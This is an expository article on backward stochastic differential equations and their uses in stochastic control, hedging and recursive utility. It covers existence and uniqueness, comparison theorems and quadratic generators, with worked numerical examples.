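# Backward stochastic differential equations in stochastic control, recursive utility and time-consistent choice

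## What a backward stochastic differential equation is

A backward stochastic differential equation (BSDE) is an equation for a randomly changing quantity that must take a specified value at a fixed future date. Solving a BSDE means working back from that date to find the quantity at every earlier one, using at each date only the information available by then. An ordinary equation of motion is instead solved forward from a known present. People who price financial contracts use BSDEs to calculate what a future payment is worth today. In stochastic control, BSDEs give the value of acting optimally and the shadow prices that characterize an optimal action. Economists use them to define the utility of someone whose current satisfaction depends on the satisfaction they expect later.

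The standard form, used for instance by El Karoui, Peng and Quenez (1997), in *Backward Stochastic Differential Equations in Finance*, is

−dY_t = f(t, Y_t, Z_t) dt − Z_t dW_t,  with Y_T = ξ.

Here T is the final date and ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the quantity that Y must equal at T, called the terminal condition. The function f is the generator, W is random noise, and Y and Z are both unknown. The equation needs the second unknown, Z, for a reason related to information, and explaining it requires a few notions from probability.

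### Noise, information and fair games

Brownian motion, written W, is the usual model of continuous random noise. It starts at 0, its path has no jumps, and its change over any period of length h is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance h, independent of everything that happened before. One can picture it as the limit, as h shrinks to 0, of a random walk that moves up or down by √h on the toss of a fair coin every h units of time. Steps of size √h keep the total variance up to time T equal to T, however small h is.

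A filtration is the growing record of what an observer has learned. F_t is everything known at time t, here only the path of W up to t. A process is adapted if its value at each time t depends only on F_t. A share price is adapted, but a process whose value today is tomorrow's share price is not. An investor's decisions must also be adapted.

The conditional expectation E[ξ | F_t] is the average of ξ over all the ways the path could continue from what the observer has seen so far. Among forecasts of ξ made at time t, it has the smallest average squared error, and it changes as new information arrives. A martingale is a process whose expected future value, given what has been observed so far, is its present value, like a gambler's fortune in a fair game. W is a martingale, but W_t² is not, because it grows by h on average over a period of length h. Successive forecasts of the same quantity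 always form a martingale, because a forecaster who expects to raise the forecast tomorrow should already have raised it today.

The Itô integral ∫ Z dW is the total winnings of a gambler who holds a stake Z_s on W at each instant s and must fix the stake before seeing the next movement. Each bet is fair, so the winnings are a martingale if the stakes are suitably limited, usually by requiring the integral of Z² over time to have a finite expected value. Without some such limit, the game can stop being fair. El Karoui and colleagues recall Dudley's construction of stakes whose winnings at time T equal 1 with certainty.

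Itô's formula is the chain rule for functions of W. Ordinary calculus discards the square of a small change, but a coin step of ±√h has square h, which is as large as the time step itself and adds up. So for a smooth function u(t, x),

du(t, W_t) = (∂u/∂t + ½ ∂²u/∂x²) dt + (∂u/∂x) dW_t.

For u = x² this gives d(W_t²) = 2W_t dW_t + dt. The dt term makes W_t² grow at a constant rate on average, so W_t² is not a martingale.

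### Choosing under uncertainty

Much of the interest in BSDEs comes from control problems. Pham (2005), in *On some recent aspects of stochastic control and their applications*, describes the standard kind. A state X follows dX = b(t, X, α) dt + σ(t, X, α) dW, where α is the action the controller chooses at each moment based on what is known then. For a saver, X might be wealth and α the amounts to spend and to put into shares, with b the average growth of wealth and σ the size of the risk. The controller maximizes the expected total of a running reward collected until T and a final reward that depends on X_T. The value function v(t, x) is the largest expected total obtainable from time t onward if the state is then x.

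Bellman's principle, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, is that someone who has followed an optimal plan up to some date θ, and has learned what there was to learn by then, still does best to carry on with it. In symbols, v(t, x) is the largest attainable value of

E[ rewards collected between t and θ + v(θ, X_θ) ].

To choose well now, the controller needs to know only the immediate rewards and the value of the positions that might come next, so such problems are solved backward from the end. The principle holds because if a better continuation existed at θ, the controller could have included it in the original plan and raised the expected total. This argument is short, but Pham notes that the rigorous proof is technical and that a complete one is hard to find in the literature. One difficulty is that X_θ is random when viewed from time t but known to the controller at θ, and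 a proof has to handle both cases.

That argument requires the controller's preferences to be time-consistent. A ranking of plans is time-consistent if, whenever two plans agree until some date and one of them is preferred from then on in every case, that one is also preferred at the start. Ranking plans by expected total reward is time-consistent as long as the rewards do not depend on the date from which the agent evaluates them. Many ordinary preferences are not time-consistent. Suppose that in January someone would rather have 110 euros on 2 December than 100 euros on 1 December, but when 1 December comes, whatever has happened in between, the same person prefers the 100 euros at once. The two plans agree until 1 December, but the ranking reverses on that day, so the person will abandon the plan that was best in January.

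### Why the equation cannot simply be run backward

Without randomness, a condition at the final date is no harder to handle than one at the start, because replacing t by T − t turns one into the other. With randomness, this does not work even in the simplest case. *An Introduction to Mean Field Games using probabilistic methods* (2019) shows this with an example from Yong and Zhou's textbook on stochastic control. With f = 0 and no noise term, the equation is dY_t = 0 with Y_T = ξ, and its only solution is Y_t = ξ. If ξ is, say, the square of W at the final date, then the value of Y at time 0 is not known until T. Because this solution uses future information, it is adapted only when ξ is a constant.

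The natural fix is to replace ξ with its forecast at time t, Y_t = E[ξ | F_t]. This process is adapted, and it still equals ξ at time T because ξ is known by then. But it is not constant, so it no longer satisfies dY_t = 0, and we need to find the equation it does satisfy.

The martingale representation theorem answers it. When all the information comes from W, every martingale with finite variance is a starting value plus the winnings from betting on W, for exactly one choice of stakes Z:

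Y_t = Y_0 + ∫_0^t Z_s dW_s.

Suppose a fair coin toss decides the next change in a martingale. The change averages zero, so if it is +a on heads it must be −a on tails, and the single number a describes it completely. Brownian motion is the limit of many such tosses, and Z_t corresponds to a at each instant. If a die decided the change, one number would not be enough. *A General Theory of Finite State Backward Stochastic Difference Equations* (Cohen and Elliott, 2008) develops a discrete-time version of the theory and gives Z one entry for each possible outcome. The condition on information also matters, because if ξ also depended on an unrelated event that the observer sees halfway through, no bet on W could reproduce the jump in the forecast. The representation would then need an additional martingale, uncorrelated with W, as in the general statement in *Second order backward SDE with random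 terminal time* (2018).

Writing the representation at t and at T and subtracting gives

Y_t = ξ − ∫_t^T Z_s dW_s,

which is the BSDE with f = 0. Both terms on the right depend on what happens after t, and their difference does not. Z removes from ξ exactly the randomness that has not yet been revealed. Bouchard (2014), in *Lecture notes on BSDEs*, puts the point in the same way: the second component of the solution is there to make the first one adapted. So Z cannot be part of the data, as the volatility σ is in an ordinary stochastic equation. The final condition and the demand for adaptedness together determine it. Take the final condition away and the equation has far too many solutions, as Perkowski, in *Backward Stochastic Differential Equations*, points out. Read forward, dY_t = Z_t dW_t holds for any starting value and any stakes.

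With a generator, the same reasoning leads to

Y_t = E[ ξ + ∫_t^T f(s, Y_s, Z_s) ds | F_t ].

The value Y now is the expected final amount plus the expected accumulation of f from now until the end. If f does not involve Y or Z, computing this average gives Y directly. If it does, the average itself depends on the unknowns, and the usual method is to guess a pair (Y, Z), substitute it into f, solve the resulting simpler equation for a new pair, and repeat until the pair stops changing. The pairs converge to a single solution when f does not change too sharply with Y and Z.

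The reverse-time equations that have become popular in generative AI are also called backward equations, and *Arrow of Time in Estimation and Control* (2024) warns against confusing them with BSDEs. The solution of a reverse-time equation at t depends on the noise between t and T, whereas the solution of a BSDE at t depends only on the noise up to t.

### Two coin tosses, and the same calculation in continuous time

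A fair coin is tossed twice, with heads counted as +1 and tails as −1, and the payment ξ is the square of the sum. So ξ is 4 if the tosses match and 0 if they differ, each with probability one half. The value of ξ at any time is its expectation given the tosses so far. It is 2 before any toss and still 2 after the first, whichever way the coin fell, because the second toss matches the first with probability one half. After the second toss, the value is ξ itself.

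Cohen and Elliott solve such equations one step at a time from the end, and their method also gives Z. At each step, Z times the next toss equals the surprise in the value. After a first head, another head raises the value from 2 to 4 and a tail lowers it from 2 to 0. The surprise is 2 times the second toss, so Z = 2. After a first tail, a head leads to 0 and a tail to 4, so Z = −2. For the first toss Z = 0, because the value stays at 2 whichever face comes up. The first toss determines which face will raise the value next, so it affects the next Z but not the value of Y after that toss.

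The generator f adds one term to the calculation, so the value at each step is the expected next value plus f. If f = −0.25 Y, a discount for waiting, the value after the first toss solves Y = 2 − 0.25 Y, so it is 1.6, and the value at the start is 1.6/1.25 = 1.28. If f = −0.1 |Z|, a charge for exposure to risk, the value after the first toss is 2 − 0.2 = 1.8. It is also 1.8 at the start, because the first toss carries no exposure. Someone who had to pay ξ instead of receiving it would have the terminal condition −ξ, and the same rule would give −2.2. The value of paying ξ is therefore no longer minus the value of receiving it, as it is when f = 0 and the two values are −2 and 2.

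In continuous time the matching example is ξ = W_T². To forecast it at time t, split W_T into W_t, which is known, and the remaining change W_T − W_t, which has mean 0 and variance T − t. Squaring the sum and averaging leaves

Y_t = W_t² + T − t.

For a Brownian motion W, the process Y_t = W_t² + (T − t) solves the backward equation with zero driver and terminal value W_T². Itô's formula gives d(W_t²) = 2W_t dW_t + dt, and d(T − t) = −dt, so the dt terms cancel and dY_t = 2W_t dW_t. Hence Z_t, the coefficient of dW_t, is 2W_t. Also, Y_T = W_T², as required.

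The coin game has a solution of the same form. Write S_t for the sum after t tosses. The value is S_t² + 2 − t, which is 2 before the first toss, 2 after it, and equal to the final payment after the second. Z is 2S_t, which is 0 before the first toss and 2 or −2 before the second. In continuous time, if T = 1 and W is 1 at t = 1/2, then Y is 1.5 and Z is 2, so a rise of 0.01 in W raises Y by about 0.02. If W is −1 instead, Y is still 1.5 but Z is −2, so the same rise lowers Y by about 0.02.

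In this example, Y is a function of time and the current value of W, u(t, x) = x² + T − t, and Z is the slope of u in x. *Backward stochastic dynamics on a filtered probability space* (2009) derives the same relationship for any sufficiently regular payment that depends only on W_T. Perkowski shows that when the payment depends on another state X driven by W, Z is the slope of the value in X times the volatility of X. The function u then solves a partial differential equation, which links its rates of change in time and in the state. If the payment depends on the whole path of W, there is generally no such function of the current state, but the BSDE still makes sense.

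### What the symbols mean to a decision maker

The terminal condition ξ is what the decision maker will have, owe or enjoy at the end, and it can depend on everything that happens before then. Y_t is the value at time t of everything still to come. The generator f is the rate at which value accrues, apart from surprises. If f is the satisfaction from current consumption, then Y falls on average at rate f, because Y doesn't count satisfaction already enjoyed. Z_t is the exposure, or how much Y changes per unit of surprise in W.

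Finance gives the most concrete reading. Bouchard considers a trader who has sold a contract that pays ξ at time T and wants to know how much money to start with so as to cover the payment exactly. A share has average growth rate μ and volatility σ, and cash earns interest at rate r. If the trader has wealth Y and puts an amount π into the share, then

dY = [π(μ − r) + rY] dt + πσ dW.

Let Z = πσ and λ = (μ − r)/σ, the extra return per unit of risk. The wealth equation is then a BSDE with generator f = −(λZ + rY) and terminal condition ξ. Y_0 is the price of the contract. Z, which keeps Y adapted, also determines the hedge, because the trader should hold Z/σ in the share. With σ = 0.2 and Z = 10, that amount is 50.

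Because this f is linear in Y and Z, the solution has an explicit form. The price is the expected discounted payment, computed with adjusted probabilities under which the share grows on average at the rate r. If the trader borrows at a higher interest rate than she lends, f depends on whether π is larger than Y. It is then no longer linear and the explicit formula no longer applies, but the equation still determines a price and a hedge. The generator depends on Y differently in recursive utility, where Y is a person's own future satisfaction and affects the rate at which present satisfaction accrues.

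### Origin of the subject

The equations came out of control theory. In *Conjugate Convex Functions in Optimal Stochastic Control*, Bismut (1973) attached a dual problem to certain control problems. He found that the dual variable, which measures the marginal value of the state, satisfies a linear equation with a condition at the final date. He left the proof that this equation has exactly one solution to another work. His later survey, *An Introductory Approach to Duality in Optimal Stochastic Control* (1978), explains that the dual variable makes sense only if the controller can observe it, so it must be adapted even though its condition is set at the final date. In 1990 Étienne Pardoux and Shige Peng treated the general case, in which the generator f may be nonlinear in both Y and Z. They proved that a solution exists and is unique when f satisfies a Lipschitz condition, meaning that a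 change in Y or Z changes f by at most a fixed multiple of that change. Darrell Duffie and Larry Epstein published their recursive formulation of utility in continuous time in 1992, and El Karoui and colleagues then showed that this utility is the solution of a BSDE whose generator does not depend on Z.

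## When a BSDE has exactly one solution, and how solutions compare

Pardoux and Peng's theorem of 1990 puts conditions on the terminal condition ξ and the generator f. Suppose that E[ξ²] is finite, that the integral of f(t, 0, 0)² over time has a finite expected value, and that some constant C satisfies

|f(t, y₁, z₁) − f(t, y₂, z₂)| ≤ C(|y₁ − y₂| + |z₁ − z₂|)

at every date and for all values of y and z. Then exactly one adapted pair (Y, Z) solves −dY = f(t, Y, Z)dt − Z dW with Y_T = ξ, among the pairs for which the integrals of Y² and Z² over time have finite expected values. Mathematicians call such pairs square-integrable. Outside that class there can be other solutions, some of them very strange.

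The hedging generator −(λZ + rY) satisfies this Lipschitz condition, with C the larger of |λ| and |r|. The condition allows kinks as long as the slopes on both sides are bounded, so a penalty for risk such as −0.1|Z| also satisfies it. A generator with a Z² term does not, because its slope grows without bound as |Z| increases.

For a decision maker, existence means that every payment with finite variance has a value, and uniqueness means that two people who agree on the probabilities, f and ξ must calculate the same value.

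### Why repeated guessing converges

The proof by El Karoui and colleagues makes the method of repeated guessing precise. For any square-integrable guess (y, z), form the martingale

M_t = E[ ξ + ∫_0^T f(s, y_s, z_s) ds | F_t ],

let Z be its stakes in the martingale representation theorem, and let Y_t be M_t minus the part of the integral accumulated up to t. This pair (Y, Z) is the next guess. A solution of the BSDE is a pair that the step leaves unchanged.

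To see that there is exactly one such pair, apply the step to two different guesses. Write δy and δz for the differences between the guesses, δY and δZ for the differences between the results, and g for the difference between the two values of f. Both results equal ξ at T, so δY_T = 0, and in between dδY = −g dt + δZ dW. Choose a positive number β, to be fixed later. Itô's formula gives

d(e^{βt} δY²) = e^{βt}(β δY² − 2g δY + δZ²) dt + 2e^{βt} δY δZ dW.

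Integrate from t to T and take expectations. The dW term is a fair game and averages to zero, which leaves

E[e^{βt} δY_t²] + E∫_t^T e^{βs}(β δY² + δZ²) ds = 2 E∫_t^T e^{βs} g δY ds.

For any two numbers, 2g δY is at most β δY² + g²/β. Using this on the right-hand side cancels the β δY² on the left:

E[e^{βt} δY_t²] + E∫_t^T e^{βs} δZ² ds ≤ (1/β) E∫_t^T e^{βs} g² ds.

Now measure the size of a process φ by ‖φ‖² = E∫_0^T e^{βt} φ_t² dt. Taking t = 0 bounds ‖δZ‖² by ‖g‖²/β, and integrating over t bounds ‖δY‖² by T‖g‖²/β. The Lipschitz condition bounds g² by 2C²(δy² + δz²). Hence

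‖δY‖² + ‖δZ‖² ≤ [2(1 + T)C²/β] (‖δy‖² + ‖δz‖²).

If β is larger than 2(1 + T)C², every step brings the two guesses closer by at least a fixed proportion. (El Karoui and colleagues print C instead of C², which makes no difference to the argument.) With T = 1, C = 1 and β = 8, each step at least halves the squared distance, so after ten steps it is less than a thousandth of its original size. Repeating the step therefore produces guesses that converge to a solution. There can't be a second solution, because the step leaves every solution unchanged but would have to bring two different solutions closer together.

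The weight e^{βt} helps because an error in the guess at date s affects Y only at earlier dates, where the weight is smaller. The choice of β does not affect which processes are square-integrable, since the weight lies between 1 and e^{βT}.

In a case without risk, let f = −0.25Y, ξ = 1 and T = 1. Starting from a guess of zero, Picard iteration gives successive values for Y_0 of 1, 0.75, 0.78125 and about 0.7786. The exact value is e^{−0.25}, about 0.7788.

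### Stopping on the way, and errors in the data

Solving a BSDE from T back to any earlier date s, then from s back to 0 with Y_s as the terminal condition, gives the same result as solving from T to 0 directly. This flow property follows from uniqueness, because the original solution restricted to the dates up to s also solves the second equation. For ξ = W_T², the value at s is W_s² + T − s. The forecast of this at an earlier date t is W_t² + (s − t) + (T − s) = W_t² + T − t, the same value that solving directly from T gives. El Karoui and colleagues also prove the property for random dates that an observer can recognise when they arrive, such as the first day on which a share price reaches 50.

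Together with the comparison theorem below, the flow property makes BSDE values time-consistent.

In practice nobody knows ξ and f exactly, so it matters how far errors in them carry into Y. The calculation with e^{βt}δY² answers this as well. For two BSDEs with different data, El Karoui and colleagues obtain

E[ sup_t |Y¹_t − Y²_t|² ] ≤ K E[ |ξ¹ − ξ²|² + ∫_0^T |f¹(t, Y²_t, Z²_t) − f²(t, Y²_t, Z²_t)|² dt ],

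where K depends on T and the Lipschitz constant, and Z obeys a bound of the same kind. Estimates like this, which hold before one knows the solutions, go by the name of a priori estimates. The two generators need to be close only along the path of the second solution. Bouchard points out that the second generator need not even be Lipschitz, as long as its equation has a solution. So a modeller can replace an awkward generator by a simpler Lipschitz one and still control the error.

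The bound can be tight or almost useless, depending on the horizon. If only ξ differs, the argument gives

|Y¹_0 − Y²_0|² ≤ e^{(2C + C²)T} E|ξ¹ − ξ²|².

With C = 0.5 and T = 1, a root-mean-square error of 0.01 in ξ changes today's value by less than 0.02. With T = 10, the same formula gives a bound of about 5. This is a worst case, and the change is far smaller for many generators, but the Lipschitz condition alone does not guarantee robustness over long horizons.

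### The linear equation

When f is linear in Y and Z, no iteration is necessary. Let f(t, Y, Z) = c_t + a_t Y + b_t Z, where a and b are bounded and all three coefficients may depend on the past. Define a discount factor Γ that starts at 1 at date t and follows

dΓ_s = Γ_s (a_s ds + b_s dW_s).

Then the square-integrable solution is

Y_t = E[ Γ_T ξ + ∫_t^T Γ_s c_s ds | F_t ].

The formula comes from the product rule. For two processes driven by W, Itô's version of the rule has one additional term, the product of their noise coefficients, which here is bΓZ. It cancels the −bΓZ that comes from f, the two terms in aY cancel as well, and what remains is

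d(ΓY) = −Γc ds + Γ(Z + bY) dW.

So ΓY plus the accumulated amount of Γc is a martingale, and its value at t is the expectation of its value at T.

Γ_T is exp(∫a ds) times exp(∫b dW − ½∫b² ds). The first factor is ordinary compounding. The second is positive and has mean 1, so multiplying by it amounts to changing the probabilities. Outcomes in which W rises get more weight if b is positive and less if b is negative. For example, if ξ = W_T, T = 1 and f = −0.4Z, the solution is Y_t = W_t − 0.4(1 − t), with Z = 1. Y_0 is −0.4, although the payment has mean zero, because b = −0.4 gives less weight to outcomes in which W rises.

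For the trader who hedges a contract, a = −r and b = −λ, and the formula is the pricing rule with adjusted probabilities. The formula also shows how the price responds to changes in parameters. El Karoui and colleagues show that if the data depend smoothly on a parameter, so does the solution, and its derivative solves the linear BSDE obtained by differentiating the original term by term. Differentiating the pricing equation with respect to a constant r, with λ held fixed, gives a linear BSDE with terminal condition 0 and c = −Y, so the derivative at date 0 is −E∫_0^T Γ_s Y_s ds. In the pricing equation ΓY is a martingale, so E[Γ_s Y_s] = Y_0 for every s, and the derivative is −T Y_0. For a payment due in two years, a rise of one percentage point in the interest rate lowers the price by about 2 per cent.

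### The comparison theorem

The factor Γ is always positive. In a linear equation, therefore, if ξ and c are never negative, Y is never negative. If Y_0 is also 0, then ξ and c must be 0 with probability one, because a positive quantity weighted by Γ would have a positive expectation. Peng's comparison theorem extends this to nonlinear scalar equations. Take two BSDEs that satisfy the Pardoux–Peng conditions and suppose that

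ξ¹ ≥ ξ² and f¹(t, Y²_t, Z²_t) ≥ f²(t, Y²_t, Z²_t).

Then Y¹_t ≥ Y²_t at every date. The comparison is also strict, meaning that if Y¹_0 = Y²_0, then ξ¹ = ξ², the two generators agree along the second solution, and Y¹ and Y² coincide.

The proof turns the difference of two nonlinear equations into a linear one. Write f¹(Y¹, Z¹) − f²(Y², Z²) as

[f¹(Y¹, Z¹) − f¹(Y², Z¹)] + [f¹(Y², Z¹) − f¹(Y², Z²)] + [f¹(Y², Z²) − f²(Y², Z²)].

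Call the bracket in which only Y changes a·δY, where a is the bracket divided by Y¹ − Y² (or 0 when they are equal). In the same way, call the bracket in which only Z changes b·δZ. The Lipschitz condition keeps a and b between −C and C. The remaining bracket is c, and it is nonnegative by assumption. So δY solves a linear BSDE with terminal condition ξ¹ − ξ² ≥ 0, and the formula above gives

δY_t = E[ Γ_T (ξ¹ − ξ²) + ∫_t^T Γ_s c_s ds | F_t ] ≥ 0.

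This makes preferences monotone, since a decision maker who values outcomes with such an equation never ranks a smaller outcome above a larger one. If ξ¹ exceeds ξ² only on an event of probability one in a million and equals it otherwise, ξ¹ still has a strictly higher value today. The same holds for consumption if f increases with it, because a higher consumption plan then gives a larger generator.

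Comparing f = −κ|Z|, where κ > 0, with f = 0 also shows that someone who penalizes exposure to risk never values ξ above its expected value. The two are equal only if Z is zero throughout, in which case ξ carries no risk. Similarly, a higher interest rate for borrowing than for lending adds a nonnegative term to the trader's generator, so the contract's price is at least as high as it would be with a single rate, and strictly higher if her hedge ever requires borrowing.

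The comparison theorem also implies that a decision maker likes to diversify when f is jointly concave in Y and Z. The average of the solutions for ξ¹ and ξ² has terminal value (ξ¹ + ξ²)/2. Its driver is the average of f at the two solutions, which by concavity is at most f at the average solution. The theorem then implies that the value of an equal mixture of the two payments is at least the average of their separate values.

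### Prices that can be anything

These results depend on restricting solutions to square-integrable pairs. For f = 0 and ξ = 0, the square-integrable solution is Y = Z = 0. But a gambler who holds a stake of 1/√(T − t) on W until her total winnings reach 1, and then stops, is sure to win 1 before T. Until she stops, the variance accumulated by date t is ln(T/(T − t)), which grows without limit as t approaches T. Her winnings therefore move like a Brownian motion that runs for an unlimited time, which eventually reaches 1. Dudley's construction uses stakes of this kind.

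Let X be 1 minus her winnings. X starts at 1, ends at 0, and satisfies the BSDE with f = 0 and ξ = 0. A trader whose wealth follows X is certain to lose her initial one euro, which is why Michael Harrison and Stanley Pliska called this a "suicide strategy". El Karoui and colleagues adapt it to a market with interest and a risk premium by dividing X by the discount factor. If (Y, Z) is one hedge for a contract, adding k times the suicide strategy gives another hedge for the same contract that costs Y_0 + k, so any number is a possible price.

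The stakes have an infinite expected sum of squares, so the Pardoux–Peng class excludes them. Forbidding negative wealth excludes only negative k, where the trader bets on the gambler's sure win and may run up unlimited losses on the way. Positive k is still allowed because X never falls below zero. Under that rule the contract has many hedges, and its price is the starting wealth of the cheapest one.

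Square integrability alone does not guarantee uniqueness. *Backward and reflected backward stochastic differential equations under initial enlargement* (Ouknine and Elmansouri, 2026) considers an agent who knows W_T at time 0 but not the path that leads there. For this agent, W has drift α_t = (W_T − W_t)/(T − t), the remaining distance divided by the remaining time, and subtracting the accumulated drift leaves a new Brownian motion. Rewritten in terms of this new noise, the equation with f = 0 and ξ = W_T has generator −α_t Z. Two square-integrable pairs solve it: Y_t = W_t with Z = 1, which is the forecast of someone who does not know W_T, and Y_t = W_T with Z = 0, which is the value the agent already knows. The Pardoux–Peng theorem does not apply because the slope α_t has variance 1/(T − t), so no constant C bounds it near time T.

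Uniqueness can also fail without any randomness, if f is too steep at a single point. Fan, Hu and Tang (2023), in *1D nonlinear backward stochastic differential equations*, give the example f = √|Y| with ξ = 0. For every c between 0 and T, the function that equals (c − t)²/4 up to c and 0 afterwards is a solution. With T = 2, someone who will receive nothing at the end could consistently value this prospect at anything between 0 and 1 today, because the rate of accrual depends on the value itself and the accruals add up to whichever value was chosen. One way to choose among such solutions is to take the smallest. Bouchard recalls a result of Lepeletier and San Martín that a scalar BSDE has a smallest solution whenever f is continuous and grows at most linearly. In the example it is zero.

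### Several values at once, and sudden jumps

The Pardoux–Peng theorem also covers systems, in which Y is a list of values and the generator of each may depend on all of them, but the comparison theorem does not. Suppose Ann resents Ben's good fortune, so that Ben's value V has generator 0 and Ann's value U has generator −V. If both end with 0, both values are 0 throughout. If Ben is instead sure to end with 1 and Ann still ends with 0, V is 1 and U at time t is −(T − t). Both terminal conditions are at least as large as before, but Ann's value is lower at every time before T.

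Dependence on the other person's exposure has the same effect. Suppose Ann's generator is R, the sensitivity of Ben's value to the noise, and Ben's final amount rises from 0 to e^{−W_T}, which is always positive. Ben's value falls when W rises, so R is negative, and with T = 1 Ann's value at the start drops from 0 to about −1.65. *Multidimensional Backward Stochastic Differential Equations with Left-Lipschitz Coefficients* notes that the components interact through the generator, so Y need not rise with ξ. In the proof, linearising now produces a matrix instead of the factor Γ, and that matrix can have negative entries.

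Hu and Peng (2006), in *On the comparison theorem for multidimensional BSDEs*, found a condition that is both necessary and sufficient. Xu (2009), in *Necessary and sufficient condition for the comparison theorem*, states it for Lipschitz generators that are continuous in time. For some constant K, all y and y′, and all z and z′,

−4⟨y⁻, f¹(t, y⁺ + y′, z) − f²(t, y′, z′)⟩ ≤ 2 Σ |z_k − z′_k|² + K|y⁻|²,

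where y⁺ and y⁻ are the positive and negative parts of y, the brackets stand for a sum of products over components, and the sum on the right runs over the components k in which y is negative. With one component this reduces to f¹ ≥ f². For several components and a single generator, let y have one negative entry, −ε in place k, set z_k = z′_k, divide by ε and let ε shrink to 0. The generator of component k must not depend on the sensitivities of the other components, and it must not fall when their values rise. Ann's envy violates the requirement on values, and her reaction to Ben's exposure violates the one on sensitivities.

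*Comparison theorem for Brownian multidimensional BSDEs via jump processes* (Kharroubi, 2011) does not require continuity in time, but makes somewhat stronger assumptions about how the values interact. It uses an independent random process that selects one component of the system at a time and switches between components at random times. This turns the system into a single scalar equation whose value jumps at each switch, and a comparison theorem for equations with jumps then gives the comparison result for the system.

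With jumps, comparison can fail even for a single value. Suppose events arrive at random at an average rate of one per year, and ξ is 1 if at least one occurs before T and 0 otherwise. Let U be the amount by which the value would jump if an event occurred now, and let f = −2U, a charge twice as large as the average gain from the exposure. Before any event, the value is 1 − e^{T−t}. With T = 1 it starts at −1.72, although the payment is never negative. This happens because each event multiplies the discount factor Γ by 1 − 2 = −1, which changes its sign. *Reflections on BSDEs* (2023) therefore imposes a condition that keeps such a multiplier positive, and notes that comparison is false in general without it.

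### Steeper generators and longer horizons

Later work has relaxed both the Lipschitz condition and the finite variance of ξ. Fan and colleagues survey the scalar case, where faster growth of f in Z requires stronger moment conditions on ξ. A finite mean is enough if f grows no faster than |Z|^α for some α < 1, and a finite p-th moment for any p > 1 is enough if growth is linear. If f grows like |Z|², ξ must be bounded or have finite exponential moments. If f grows faster than |Z|², an equation may have no solution or many.

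In Y, the useful relaxation is one-sided. Bouchard presents a theorem, which goes back to Darling and Pardoux, for generators that are continuous, grow at most linearly, are Lipschitz in Z and satisfy

(y₁ − y₂)(f(t, y₁, z) − f(t, y₂, z)) ≤ κ(y₁ − y₂)².

Such a generator may decrease arbitrarily steeply in Y, but it may not increase with slope greater than κ. This suffices for uniqueness because the calculation with e^{βt}δY² needs only an upper bound on the product of δY and the difference in f. To prove existence, one first fixes z, approximates f by Lipschitz generators and passes to the limit. One then handles the dependence on Z by a contraction over a short time interval and repeats the argument backward from the terminal time, interval by interval.

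The one-sided condition guarantees weak comparison but not strict comparison. Fan and colleagues' example is f = −2√Y for positive Y and 0 otherwise. With ξ = 0 the solution is 0, and with ξ = T² it is Y_t = t², so someone with this generator would value a sure payment of T² at 0 today. The same can happen with a random payment. If f = −(3/2)|Z|^{2/3} and ξ = W_T⁴/4, then Y_t = W_t⁴/4, so the payment is worth 0 at the start even though it is positive with probability one. (Fan and colleagues print 3 in place of 3/2, but Itô's formula requires 3/2.) In both cases the slope of the generator is infinite at zero, and the linearised discount factor can fall to zero.

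A generator that falls with Y also makes very long horizons manageable. Suppose f falls at a rate of at least ρ as Y rises, as it does when the agent discounts at the rate ρ, and suppose it changes by at most L per unit of Z. Repeating the calculation for two terminal conditions gives

|Y¹_0 − Y²_0|² ≤ e^{−(2ρ − L²)T} E|ξ¹ − ξ²|².

With ρ = 0.05 and L = 0.1, a difference of 1 in what happens after a hundred years changes today's value by at most about 0.011. When 2ρ exceeds L², the solutions therefore converge as T goes to infinity, and the limit needs no terminal condition, as long as f(t, 0, 0) and the terminal amounts do not grow too fast. *Multidimensional BSDEs with Uniformly Continuous Generators and General Time Intervals* credits Chen and Wang with the first existence and uniqueness theorem for general terminal times. A Purdue doctoral thesis, *Backward forward stochastic differential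 equations*, treats finite and infinite horizons for equations that come from stochastic differential utility, and studies how the solution responds to changes in the filtration. The generator of Epstein–Zin utility, which separates aversion to risk from willingness to shift consumption over time, is in general not Lipschitz and needs separate theorems.

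## Quadratic generators and attitudes to risk

An agent with exponential utility ranks payments by the expected value of −e^{−λξ}, where λ > 0 measures her aversion to risk. Her certainty equivalent for ξ is the sure amount she likes exactly as much. For a coin toss that pays a or −a, this amount is −(1/λ) log[(e^{λa} + e^{−λa})/2], which is close to −λa²/2 when a is small. With λ = 2 and a = 0.1 it is −0.00993, and the approximation gives −0.01. Someone with exposure Z to Brownian noise faces a toss of size Z√h in each short period h, so risk costs her about (λ/2)Z²h. The BSDE that accumulates these charges has the generator

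f = −(λ/2)|Z|².

Quadratic terms with a plus sign come from costly effort. Suppose the agent can add a drift α to W at a cost of kα²/2 per unit of time. The drift raises her value at rate αZ, so her net gain per unit of time is αZ − kα²/2, which is largest at α = Z/k. The generator is this maximum, |Z|²/(2k).

Trading can remove part of a quadratic charge for risk. Bouchard considers an investor with exponential utility of coefficient η who owes ξ at T. She trades a share with growth rate μ and volatility σ, at an interest rate of zero, and may hold only certain amounts a. Y_0 is the amount that would compensate her for the debt, and the generator is the smallest value of (η/2)(aσ − Z)² − aμ over the permitted a. If every amount is permitted, the generator is linear in Z. If instead μ = 0, σ = 0.2 and she may hold at most 50, long or short, she can fully hedge any exposure up to 10, so the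 generator is zero when |Z| ≤ 10. For larger exposures it is (η/2)(|Z| − 10)².

The Pardoux–Peng theorem does not cover these generators, because their slope in Z is unbounded. An error of 0.01 in Z changes f about a hundred times more when Z is near 100 than when it is near 1, so successive approximations need not converge.

### The exponential change of variable

For f = −(λ/2)|Z|², a change of variable replaces the iteration. The BSDE reads dY = (λ/2)Z² dt + Z dW. Let P = e^{−λY}. Itô's formula gives

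dP = −λP dY + ½λ²P Z² dt = −λPZ dW.

The two dt terms cancel, so P is a martingale if its stakes are suitably limited, and its value at t is the forecast of its final value e^{−λξ}. Taking logarithms,

Y_t = −(1/λ) log E[e^{−λξ} | F_t].

This is the entropic certainty equivalent. It tends to the conditional expectation E[ξ | F_t] as λ tends to 0. Under mild conditions, every time-consistent valuation that depends only on the payment's probability distribution has this form.

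For ξ = W_T, the expectation of e^{−λW_T} is e^{λ²T/2}, so Y_0 = −λT/2. With λ = 2 and T = 1, the value is −1, although ξ has mean 0. In this case Y_t = W_t − (1 − t) and Z = 1 throughout, so the value rises by 1 on average between times 0 and 1 as the remaining risk falls to zero. Doubling the payment to 2W_T gives an initial value of −4, because the reduction for risk is proportional to the square of the exposure. Adding a sure amount to ξ adds the same amount to the value.

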